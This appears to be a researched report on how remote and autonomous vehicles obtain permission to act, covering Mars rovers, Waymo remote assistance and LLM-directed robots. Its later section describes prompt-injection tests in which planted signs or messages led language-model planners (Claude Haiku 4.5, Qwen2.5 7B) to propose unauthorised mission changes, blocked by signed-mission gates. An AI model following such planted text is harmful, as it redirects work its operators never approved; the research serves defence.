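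Until 2026, only Earth could restore the full corridor. After each drive, the rover sent a panorama, and specialists matched it with orbital images to find the rover's exact position. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) explains that the position error could reach 35 m on a long drive. The rover might then stop early because it could be too close to a hazard, and wait a day or more for an answer from Earth. According to Verma, the chief engineer of robotic operations, the usual answer was that the rover was not lost, was safe and should keep going.

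Since February 2026, the rover has been able to make this match itself. It stops, takes a panorama, compares it with a stored orbital map and finds its position to within about 25 cm in two minutes. The engineers had tested the method on pictures from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time.

They also had to guard against the software reporting a wrong position with high confidence. The matching runs on a fast commercial processor that the rover originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Some of the processor's memory is damaged, which shifted the calculated position by 1 mm in tests. The software now avoids the damaged part and repeats the calculation, and one of the main computers checks that the results agree. Repeating the calculation catches random errors but not a mistake in the orbital map, which would produce the same wrong position every time.

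JPL says the rover can now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth. It confirms its own position on board, but operators on Earth still set the route and the forbidden areas. A longer drive also requires enough battery charge, and someone must first study the ground ahead.

### What waiting for Earth costs

Perseverance had driven 45.22 km by October 2026, a record for any vehicle on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* attributes about 90% of that distance to AutoNav. The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity used a simpler version of AutoNav for about 5% of their driving distance.

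Perseverance travelled 759 m through a field of boulders on six driving sols. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* quotes an estimate by a team member who worked on the drive that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more sols. The estimate does not come from a trial with both rovers, but it fits the way they work. Curiosity's navigation is less capable, so it has to stop more often for people to look at what lies ahead.

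A rover loses less by waiting if it stops somewhere interesting, because it can study rocks in the meantime. It loses most on long transfers between scientific sites, and on weekends and holidays, when the team on Earth may not write new plans. JPL introduced drives over several sols partly for those periods. The first, in early 2022, covered 509.75 m over three sols, and Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports a later three-day drive of 699.9 m.

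These long plans take more work to check. The engineers can't know exactly where the first sol's drive will end, so the second sol's plan has to work from a range of starting points. They also have to review three times as many route segments in one working day.

### Two drives planned with a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m respectively, according to NASA, following waypoints that a generative AI model had drafted. JPL engineers worked with the AI company Anthropic and used its Claude models, which can interpret images as well as text.

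A waypoint is a fixed place where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners usually put them no more than 100 m apart. For these drives, the work went as follows:

1. The engineers gave the model orbital pictures, data on the slope of the ground and material from their years of driving the rover.
2. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a route.
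3. It criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's own planning language.
4. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.
5. They reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* is the main source for the details of the second, third and fifth steps. NASA confirms the use of the model, the orbital data, the simulation and the distances, but its announcement mentions no changes and describes a route made without input from human route planners. In Anthropic's more detailed account, the drivers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor because ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

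The two accounts also differ on the data, with NASA stating that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners and Anthropic stating that it had not seen those ground-level pictures. Anthropic's version explains why the drivers needed to make the change, and it is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company.

The correction was small but important, because a simulation can test a route only against the terrain it contains. If the orbital data blur the edge of a sand ripple, the virtual rover may cross safely where the real one would sink. The reviewers had a second source of evidence, so they could find an error that the model and the simulation might both have missed.

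The model proposed a route but had no authority to release it. The engineers still issued the grant, and AutoNav steered around obstacles between waypoints. On NASA's map of the second drive, the planned and actual tracks lie close together. This suggests the route was good, but two drives with expert review can't show how often the model would make a dangerous mistake without that review.

According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. Route planning is only part of the 6.5-hour shift, so the shift would shrink by less than half. NASA does not appear to have announced further drives of this kind. In October 2026, Verma still described using generative AI for routes as something the team was exploring.

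### Placing gates by communication delay

A planner can calculate how far the vehicle would travel while waiting for a confirmation. If the final check on an ATV takes five minutes, a craft moving at 7 cm/s covers 21 m, more than the distance left at S4. The craft therefore has to come to a full stop at the gate while the controllers decide. In the Jules Verne timetable, the craft spent 57 of its last 84 minutes waiting at hold points, which was reasonable for a delivery that happened about once a year.

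The same density of gates would greatly slow a rover. If Earth had had to approve each ten-metre segment of the December drives, at one per sol, the 456 m would have taken 46 sols instead of two. When confirmation is slow, the planner has to lengthen each grant and replace some of the missing checks with onboard ones. Without those onboard checks, a longer grant would let the rover carry a position error further.

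Gates also belong where a vehicle can wait safely, which can rule out a gate during flight. Each of Ingenuity's 72 flights lasted less than three minutes, which is shorter than the minimum time a signal takes to travel from Mars to Earth, so the helicopter could not have hovered while waiting for an answer. Its team approved each flight as a whole and put the gates between flights, when the helicopter was on the ground. The energy left at a gate similarly limits how long a drone on Earth can wait.

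In 2009, the Mars rover Spirit drove into soft sand and never got free. Standing still did it no immediate harm, but it could no longer act on a new authorisation to drive. A vehicle's planned stopping points should therefore be on ground it can drive away from.

Operators must decide how a vehicle will abort a stage before that stage begins, and the longer the communication delay, the more of the abort the vehicle must handle itself. An astronaut watching the ATV on a screen could choose between HOLD and ESCAPE. A Mars rover's plan has to state in advance which activities depend on a successful drive and which should happen anyway. For example, the rover should take its post-drive pictures even if the drive fails, because that is when they are most useful to engineers.

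Rovers still need long grants when people take hours to make the check, even if signals arrive quickly. Radio signals reach the Moon in little more than a second, but *Lunar Rover Localization Using Craters as Landmarks* (2022) describes proposed missions that would have to cover up to 1,800 km there in four Earth years. That is an average of 1.2 km a day, in drives of several kilometres between contacts. The paper therefore proposes that the rover find its own position from craters, so that it need not stop while people match its pictures with a map.

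## Remote confirmation for robotaxis

A robotaxi that cannot determine whether it may proceed can send a request to a remote assistant, a person in a distant office who usually answers within seconds. The teams that cleared the ATV to dock had up to 37 minutes at a single hold point. The robotaxi service run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows how remote confirmation works and how it can fail.

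### Advice and remote driving

A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle over a radio link, while a remote assistant only supplies information or advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that under a 2023 industry best practice, the vehicle alone decides how to carry out the assistant's suggestion safely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote assistants, including Aurora, which operates driverless trucks.

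According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, which software passes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant has not been watching the car before then. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that assistants can view live pictures from the car's exterior cameras. They may answer a question, pick a lane or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car still does all the steering and braking, and it can reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, the car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

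The car can proceed without waiting for an answer to many of these requests. Waymo says that the car sometimes sends a request when it could confidently proceed anyway, and that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. Other requests require the car to wait. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo explained that a car requesting confirmation at an unlit traffic signal waits until an assistant has dealt with the request.

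In such a case the assistant acts as the controller, and the answer is a grant to pass one obstacle or junction. Waymo has published no expiry time for an answer. No one is well placed to revoke it either, because the assistant returns to a pool and takes a request from another car. The car itself therefore has to detect any change in the situation. If it loses the connection, it is designed to pull over in a suitable place.

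May Mobility, another of the seven companies, comes closer to a formal system of grants. Its vehicles have a set of pre-approved driving behaviours, and an assistant can approve a manoeuvre outside that set.

The line between advice and driving is not always clear. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's assistants can take over a car and drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers.

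### Staffing and response times

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. Only American staff handle the most complex cases, such as collisions.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests means little because the car withdraws most of them. Markey's office replied that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without the figure. Publishing only the number of requests in which an answer changed what the car did would largely address Waymo's second objection.

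The staffing figures set an upper limit on how often assistants can answer requests. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 miles driven each hour for every assistant on duty. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate must be lower, probably much lower, because long queues would form if assistants never paused.

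The median time for a message to travel one way between a car and an American centre is about 150 milliseconds, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels 2.3 m in the shorter time and 3.9 m in the longer. The full wait for an answer, including the person's thinking time, averages "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, the same car would travel 78 m.

Markey's office criticises the transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies. It cites research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but found no such threshold for remote assistance. A stopped car can usually wait an extra tenth of a second safely. The more serious danger is that a light changes or a pedestrian moves during the seconds the remote assistant takes to decide.

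Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. The company measures their correctness and handling time, and supervisors could encourage hasty answers if they give handling time too much weight. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the 2023 best practice. The audit covered training and procedures, but Waymo has not published how often its assistants give a wrong answer.

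### A red light in San Francisco

One morning in January 2024, a Waymo car with a passenger was waiting at a red light in San Francisco and moved off before the light changed. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it.

This sequence comes from Waymo's own account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-6981* (2024). The account is not a finding by the regulator. It describes the crossing and the fall and lists no reported injuries, but it doesn't explain why the car moved. The claim that a remote assistant wrongly told the car to go rests on press reports from March 2024.

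If those reports are right, the assistant misjudged the light or the car's position, and the car accepted an instruction to pass a red light even though its own cameras are built to recognise one. The car braked for the moped, so its collision avoidance worked. The failure was in deciding whether it had permission to enter the junction at all. Under Chepuri and Srivastava's distinction between safety and authorisation, a second test would have checked that permission.

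### A school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that shows its stop signals. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a car that did not. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but can't enforce them.

The events took place at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight on a road with two through-lanes in each direction:

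1. A westbound school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed, in the lane to the Waymo car's right.
6. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
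7. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain the wrong answer. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence or received outdated pictures because of a slow connection. Neither looks likely to be the main cause, because the assistant was in Michigan, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the arms stayed out from before the question until after the answer.

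The wording of the question made mistakes more likely. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could deny either. A "No" also allowed the car to proceed, so an assistant who answered "No" because they couldn't make out the signals in the picture would have sent the car past the bus.

The car then abandoned its own correct decision because of a one-word answer. Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their vehicles ignore unsafe advice, and his office treated this case as evidence against that assurance. The assurance holds best for things the car can see clearly, such as the cyclist in Waymo's example. It is much weaker when the car asks because its own sensors can't settle a fact, since the car then has little evidence to contradict the answer.

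Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the earlier cases to a software release of August 2025. After stopping for a bus, a car could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The correction made the car prioritise staying stopped over letting the bus proceed, but it could not prevent an assistant from giving a wrong answer two months later.

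Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had installed it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The number of later incidents that involved an assistant is not public, so it is unclear whether the January case is typical.

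Among other fixes, Waymo met with the Austin school district in December 2025 to review data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Waymo's general policy is to withdraw an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and require retraining. This policy deals with the assistant but does not change the question the assistant is asked or how much the car relies on the answer.

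Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, which gives the claim some support. But every car in the fleet sends the same badly worded question, whereas a human driver's mistake affects only one car.

### A power cut and a queue

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. The cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

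Waymo's daily total, which counts only successful crossings, does not by itself explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check and been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., they would have kept only about five assistants busy. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than usual, or included many from cars that were already stuck.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that another cause was poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might have released a car that was still blocked. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, also saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

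Waiting was the cautious choice for each car, but it was safe only where the car was out of the way. Smith argues that this affects how regulators should classify the system. On the industry's usual scale, a Level 4 vehicle reaches a safe stop without human help, while a Level 3 vehicle relies on a person as the fallback. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs in Level 3.

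During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it also announced better emergency procedures and a software update that lets cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update shortens the queue by removing some gates, but nobody then checks those crossings, so their safety depends on how well the car handles a dark junction alone.

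### Approval and veto

A system can require a person's approval before it acts (management by consent), or it can announce an action and proceed unless the person objects in time (management by exception). The two differ most when the person is too busy to answer, because a vehicle that needs approval waits, while one subject to a veto goes ahead unchecked.

Approval protects only if people notice what is wrong with a proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance set incompatible goals, and in others, the aircraft's automation was about to carry out the clearance inappropriately.

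The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation continue, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Someone checking that a proposal includes the right action can easily overlook an extra one.

These were professionals flying the aircraft themselves, with a stake in the outcome. A robotaxi assistant has less context because they have just joined a scene that the car has been tracking for some time, but most of the questions they answer are simpler than a descent clearance.

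Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two rules directly in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. They worked manually, with software that needed their approval to act, and with software that acted unless they vetoed it. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and none of them knew in advance which kind they had.

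Approval had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, but its effects on workload, situational awareness and trust varied with the number of drones and the quality of the advice. The experiment had twelve participants and at most four drones, so it supports approval for small fleets but can't show that approval still works when one person serves dozens of vehicles.

### How many vehicles one person can check

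An operator's load is the share of working time that checks would take up:

load = vehicles × gates per hour × seconds per check / 3,600

Suppose each delivery drone makes two deliveries an hour and passes three gates on each, so it needs six checks an hour. If a check takes 30 seconds on average, each drone takes up 5% of the operator's time, and 20 drones take up all of it.

Queues form well before that, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. Assume that each drone sends its request 30 seconds before it reaches the gate. It then hovers only for as long as it has to queue behind others. A standard queueing model gives the average:

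queueing time with N drones = seconds per check × average number of requests already waiting or under review with N − 1 drones

The table assumes that the length of a check varies widely around 30 seconds and that no drone gives up.

| Drones per operator | Load | Average hover at each gate | Total over three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 7 s | 21 s |
| 10 | 50% | 21 s | 62 s |
| 12 | 60% | 29 s | 86 s |
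| 14 | 70% | 39 s | 118 s |
| 20 | 100% | 93 s | 278 s |
| 25 | 125% | 178 s | 535 s |

The drone's battery allows 100 seconds of waiting per delivery. The average wait is within that limit when one operator serves 12 drones but exceeds it with 14, although the operator's load is then only 70%. Even with ten drones, some would have to turn back because individual waits vary.

Bursts of requests are worse, and staffing that suits an average hour fails when they occur. If fog makes ten drones send requests at the same moment, the last one waits four and a half minutes before the operator looks at its request. The power cut in San Francisco similarly caused many vehicles to send requests at once.

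An operator can avoid the queue by checking faster. Keeping up with 25 drones means spending at most 24 seconds on each request, and with 40 drones at most 15. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the records will show no queue, but the operator will miss hazards. Olson and Sarter's results under time pressure suggest that this is a bad trade. Hasty answers are also harder to notice than late ones, which show up in the delivery times, because nothing reveals them until something goes wrong.

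A veto also hides operator overload. If drones may proceed after 60 seconds without an objection, an operator with 20 drones will let many of them proceed without having seen their requests.

### Better confirmations

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. If the delivery drone needs a person's approval only at the railway yard instead of at all three gates, an operator with 20 drones has a load of 33%, and the average hover falls from 93 seconds to 13. Waymo says improvements in its software have steadily reduced requests per mile. The remaining gate should come where the person can see something the machine can't. A robotaxi should ask before it enters a junction.

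Machine checks can take over the gates that don't need judgment, as they do in drone traffic services that compare flight plans for conflicts. They can also guard against a wrong human answer. The car in San Francisco braked for the moped regardless of what the assistant had told it. In Austin, a comparable rule would have kept the car still for as long as its software estimated a fair chance that a stop arm was out. The car would wait needlessly whenever the software was wrong, but the wait would be short if the bus was only picking up pupils.

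Another possible check is to have a second assistant answer the few questions where a wrong release could kill someone. If each assistant wrongly releases a car once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, both would do so once in 10,000. But their errors are not independent if they look at the same glare-filled picture, so the second assistant should at least see a different camera view or a few seconds of video.

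The content of a request matters as much as who sees it. Olson and Sarter's pilots tended to miss actions the automation took beyond those they expected, so a request should state everything that approval would set in motion, including changes in speed or equipment. The decisive picture should be part of the request itself rather than on an additional display, because Ruff and colleagues' participants always had a three-dimensional view of the scene available but used it only when they had little else to do. For a school bus, this picture could be a close-up of the stop arm and the lights, with two separate questions beneath it.

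Refusal should be the default. If an answer is late, the vehicle should stay where it is, and only an explicit statement, such as "the lights are off and the arms are folded", should release it. "Can't tell" should also be an option, and should keep the vehicle stopped. Ruff and colleagues' comparison gives this some experimental support, and the Austin case shows what can happen when a bare "No" lets the vehicle proceed.

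But a vehicle that treats no answer as a refusal needs somewhere to wait, as the power cut showed. Interiano states that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available, which limits the load before a queue forms. Both designs are sound, but neither company published results showing how well they work.

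An operator can measure how accurate its confirmations are by mixing recorded requests with known answers into the live ones. If an assistant sees 300 recordings of buses with active signals and wrongly releases the car in three, the estimated error rate is 1%. Supervisors can repeat the test at different workloads to find the workload at which accuracy drops, then limit the number of vehicles per person to stay below it.

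## Robots directed by language models

A large language model can turn a request such as "take this medicine to the nurse" into a series of robot actions, and revise them when the robot's camera shows something unexpected. But text from any source can influence the model, including a sign on a wall, a voice in the corridor or a retrieved document. The model may therefore propose an action that is physically safe but unauthorised.

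A language model drafted two routes for a Mars rover, and engineers reviewed both before the rover drove them. An indoor robot may need a new plan every few seconds, too often for a person to review each one, so software has to do most of the checking. AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, lets the model propose how to carry out a mission but does not let it change what the mission permits.

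### A signed mission in a hospital

In the paper's main example, an operator asks a robot to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The mission permits the robot to drive through the public corridor, carry that package and use its obstacle sensors. It does not permit the robot to enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver it anywhere else.

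On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or planted. The model treats it as an instruction and plans a safe route to Station 103. Runtime assurance of the kind that keeps a drone inside its boundary would not flag this route.

AuthGuard-R handles the mission as follows:

1. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. If a detail is ambiguous, such as which office "the office" means, it asks the operator.
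2. The operator checks the structured mission and signs it digitally.
3. The language model proposes an action. A converter puts the action into a fixed format and labels the source of each value.
4. An authorisation gate checks the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity, then compares the action with the mission.
5. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe.
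6. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

The new plan fails at step 4 because the signed destination is Station 101. The robot can then stop and ask the operator, who can sign a new version of the mission if the station really is closed. This delays the delivery when the notice is genuine, but it prevents a false notice from redirecting the medicine.

After 14:30, the gate rejects every action under this mission. The operator can revoke the mission earlier, which blocks the next action but does not interrupt a drive already under way. Under a separate policy, the robot may still take a few emergency actions, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help.

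### Which sources may change a mission

The labels from step 3 determine what each piece of information may affect.

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change ordinary parts of the mission |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted position and state software | Update facts such as the robot's location |
| Camera text, nearby speech, retrieved documents | Inform the plan, but not change the mission |
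| Language model | Propose actions, but not authorise them |

This works better than giving the model's whole input a single trust score, because the same input can contain a signed mission and an untrusted sign. For instance, the robot may use the sign to learn that a door is closed, but not to change its destination.

Riskier actions can require approval from more people. One operator might be enough to approve a drive along a public corridor, while entering a restricted room might also require a supervisor's approval. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend tying each approval to the exact action and mission version, so that approval to enter one restricted room does not apply to all the others.

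The rules do not stop someone from delaying the robot. Repeated false warnings could make the model keep stopping or replanning without ever proposing an unauthorised action. The operator would need a separate alarm for missions that make no progress.

### Tests with two language models

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. The safety gate alone let all eleven unauthorised actions through. The two gates together rejected all eleven and accepted all seven legitimate actions.

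The next experiment tested whether real models would propose such actions. In each of 240 trials, the planner received a task and a planted message from an untrusted source, meant to change the mission. In half the trials the messages followed fixed templates, and in the other half a second language model rewrote the message after each response.

| Planner | Followed a fixed message | Followed a rewritten message |
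|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The planners followed the planted change in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Trials in which the model ignored the message do not count as successes for the gate.

The models resisted some kinds of message better than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored all ten fixed messages that tried to change its destination but followed all ten that tried to change the object it should handle. So passing a few tests of one kind of deviation is weak evidence that a model will resist another. Both planners are small models, so these rates don't show how often the strongest current models would follow such messages.

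The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than they appear. The gate follows fixed rules, so if it correctly rejects one wrong room number, nine more trials with wrong room numbers add little. The variety of deviations matters more. Neither planner followed a message that tried to make it use a forbidden tool or sensor, so only the handwritten tests covered that case. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected the gate to a robot or a full robot simulator.

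### What the proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that an action outside the signed mission can't pass the gate unless an attacker breaks the cryptography. The proof assumes that the signing key is secret, that the gate's software has no errors, that the converter describes each action correctly and that the robot's reported position is accurate. If the position software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate will approve a delivery in the wrong room.

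A separate proof shows that nobody can reuse completed missions, provided the robot keeps a reliable record of them. If a crash leaves the robot with an old copy of that record, a completed mission could become valid again.

A valid signature does not show that the mission is well written. In an early test, the developers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left this condition out of the mission, so the gate accepted a return they had not intended. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

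*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that tries to find missing safety conditions before the robot starts. A language model lists the hazards of a command, and SafeGate then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or defer it until a person supplies missing information. If SafeGate authorises the command, it also produces a contract with three kinds of condition. For a robot carrying hot coffee, the contract might require that the cup stays upright throughout, that the table is clear before the robot sets the cup down, and that the robot stops immediately if a child comes too close.

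Deferral is useful because the gate does not have to decide while information is missing. But the fixed rules can act only on the hazards and unknowns that the language model lists, so they may miss a hazard that the model leaves out.

### Three checks on an excavator

An action that matches the mission when the operator approves it can be unauthorised a second later. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues studied this problem in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (October 2026), using a simulated excavator of about 30 tonnes. A language model proposes a task, such as dumping soil at a certain site, and trusted software turns it into an exact motion of the machine's swing, boom, arm and bucket.

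If that motion passes the first check, the excavator receives a lease for it. The lease can expire, like a zone permission in VDA 5050, but the excavator can use it only once. It specifies the action, the exact motion, the version of the mission, the machine's starting position and the permitted deviation from that position. Approval for one dump therefore cannot start another, even if both would be allowed separately.

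| Check | When | What it compares | Example of what it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the gateway issues the lease | The action with the mission, and the motion with the machine's limits | A dump outside the approved site |
| Dispatch | Immediately before the motion starts | The lease with the current mission, motion and arm position | A site that closed after approval |
| Execution | Every 10 ms during the motion | The current permission, and the arm's position with the planned one | A site that closes while the arm is moving |

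During the dispatch check, the software blocks changes to the mission and its permissions. Otherwise, the operator could close the site after the check but before the machine moved. The software also marks the lease as used before it releases the motion, so a repeated message can't start it again.

The permitted deviation is necessary because a loaded arm never stays perfectly still. Heydari Shahna and colleagues calculate it from how close the planned motion comes to the limits of the joints and hydraulic cylinders:

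permitted deviation = smallest margin − (highest joint speed × time between samples)/2

The second term covers movement between the software's samples of the motion. If the smallest margin is 0.12 radians, the fastest joint moves at 0.3 radians per second and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, the permitted deviation is 0.105 radians, or about 6 degrees. The values in the study were between 5.5 and 6.6 degrees.

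The researchers tested the gateway with 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones. It released no unauthorised motion and admitted every legitimate request. Without a gate, 504 of the attacks led to an unauthorised release, and the other 48 could not have done so under any gate. A gate that checked only whether the motion was physically possible also released 504 attacks. A gate that ran all its checks at approval but did not repeat them at dispatch released 120 attacks.

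A gate that required the excavator to be in exactly the approved position also stopped every attack, but it rejected 24 of the legitimate requests because the tool had drifted by 4 mm. In separate simulations with a full bucket, the arm drifted before all 52 delayed starts, so this gate would have rejected every one. The largest drift was about 0.2 degrees, far below the permitted deviation.

The execution check has to run outside the language model because the model is too slow. In *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a language model takes between 3 and 19 seconds to make each navigation decision. The system gives one process at a time permission to move, and a safety monitor can revoke that permission without waiting for the model. A late answer from the model can't restore the old permission, and the robot needs up-to-date information and a new authorisation before it continues.

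For the same reason, *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) leaves every task with a strict deadline to the autopilot, a safety layer on the server and, on real aircraft, a safety pilot. The model has no clock and takes about a second for each step. In that time, the delivery drone from the first section would fly 15 m.

### Revoking permission with a full bucket

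Heydari Shahna and colleagues simulated an operator closing the dump site at ten moments after the motion started, in each of four digging cases. The execution check kept all the soil off the site if it closed before dumping began, but some soil still fell there if it closed during dumping.

The table compares possible responses. "Slewing" means turning the upper part of the excavator with the load.

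| Response to the closure | Most soil on a site closed during dumping | Peak torque when stopping a slew | Time to settle after a slew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the motion | 1.23 m³ | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Freeze the arm's target position | 0.24 m³ | 102% of the limit | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop, bucket left as it is | 0.51 m³ | Not reported | Not reported |
| Planned stop, bucket curled back | 0.33 m³ | 74% of the limit | 2.1 s |

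The planned stop slows all the joints smoothly. The software tries stopping times from 0.5 to 8 seconds and uses the shortest one that keeps the joints, cylinders and hydraulic flow within their limits. It also curls the bucket back to hold the remaining soil.

When the bucket was curled back, at most 0.12 m³ of soil left it during any stop. So at least 0.21 m³ of the 0.33 m³ must already have been in the air when the site closed, and no way of stopping the arm could have kept that soil off the site.

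Freezing kept slightly more soil in the bucket but strained the machine much more during a slew. The excavator overshot the frozen target and swung back by up to 25 degrees. The planned stop avoided this but needed up to 33 degrees of further rotation. Over that angle, a bucket 8 m from the centre of rotation would travel another 4.6 m, so the site manager has to keep that arc clear of people.

These results suggest using the planned stop during slewing and freezing the arm during dumping, when the upper part of the machine probably doesn't turn much. Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not test that combination or report the load on the machine when it freezes during dumping.

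Once the site reopened, the excavator needed a new lease to finish the dump. It obtained one and completed the work in all 96 runs in which the software had interrupted it.

The main weakness of the test is that the simulated machine paused while the software calculated each stop, which took a median of 142 ms, or about 14 monitoring cycles. A real excavator turning at 30 degrees per second would rotate about 4 degrees in that time, so the planned stop would begin from the wrong position. The slowest calculations would cause a larger error. The software could avoid this error by preparing the next stop in advance, but that would need its own test.

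The guarantees also hold only if the operator, motion planner, sensors, clock and gateway all work correctly and no other program can command the hydraulics directly. The excavator's base stood still throughout the loaded tests, so the results do not cover a machine that drives or slips while it works.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, also distinguishes withdrawing a robot's authority from physically stopping it. A care robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient could cause the harm that the revocation was meant to prevent. For such a task, the designer has to decide in advance which positions are safe to stop in and how the robot reaches the nearest one after its authority ends.

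### What a gate should record

Or's review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* proposes a record with nine fields for every action that a model suggests. The table shows these fields filled in for the case where the hospital robot reads the notice.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observations | Camera picture of the notice at 14:12:05 |
| Proposed action | Take the package to Station 103 |
| Estimated state | In the public corridor, carrying the correct package |
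| Evidence that the state is reliable | Wheel sensors and laser scanner agree on the position |
| Constraints in force | Deliver to Station 101 before 14:30 |
| Decision | Block |
| Fallback | Wait at the side of the corridor and ask the operator |
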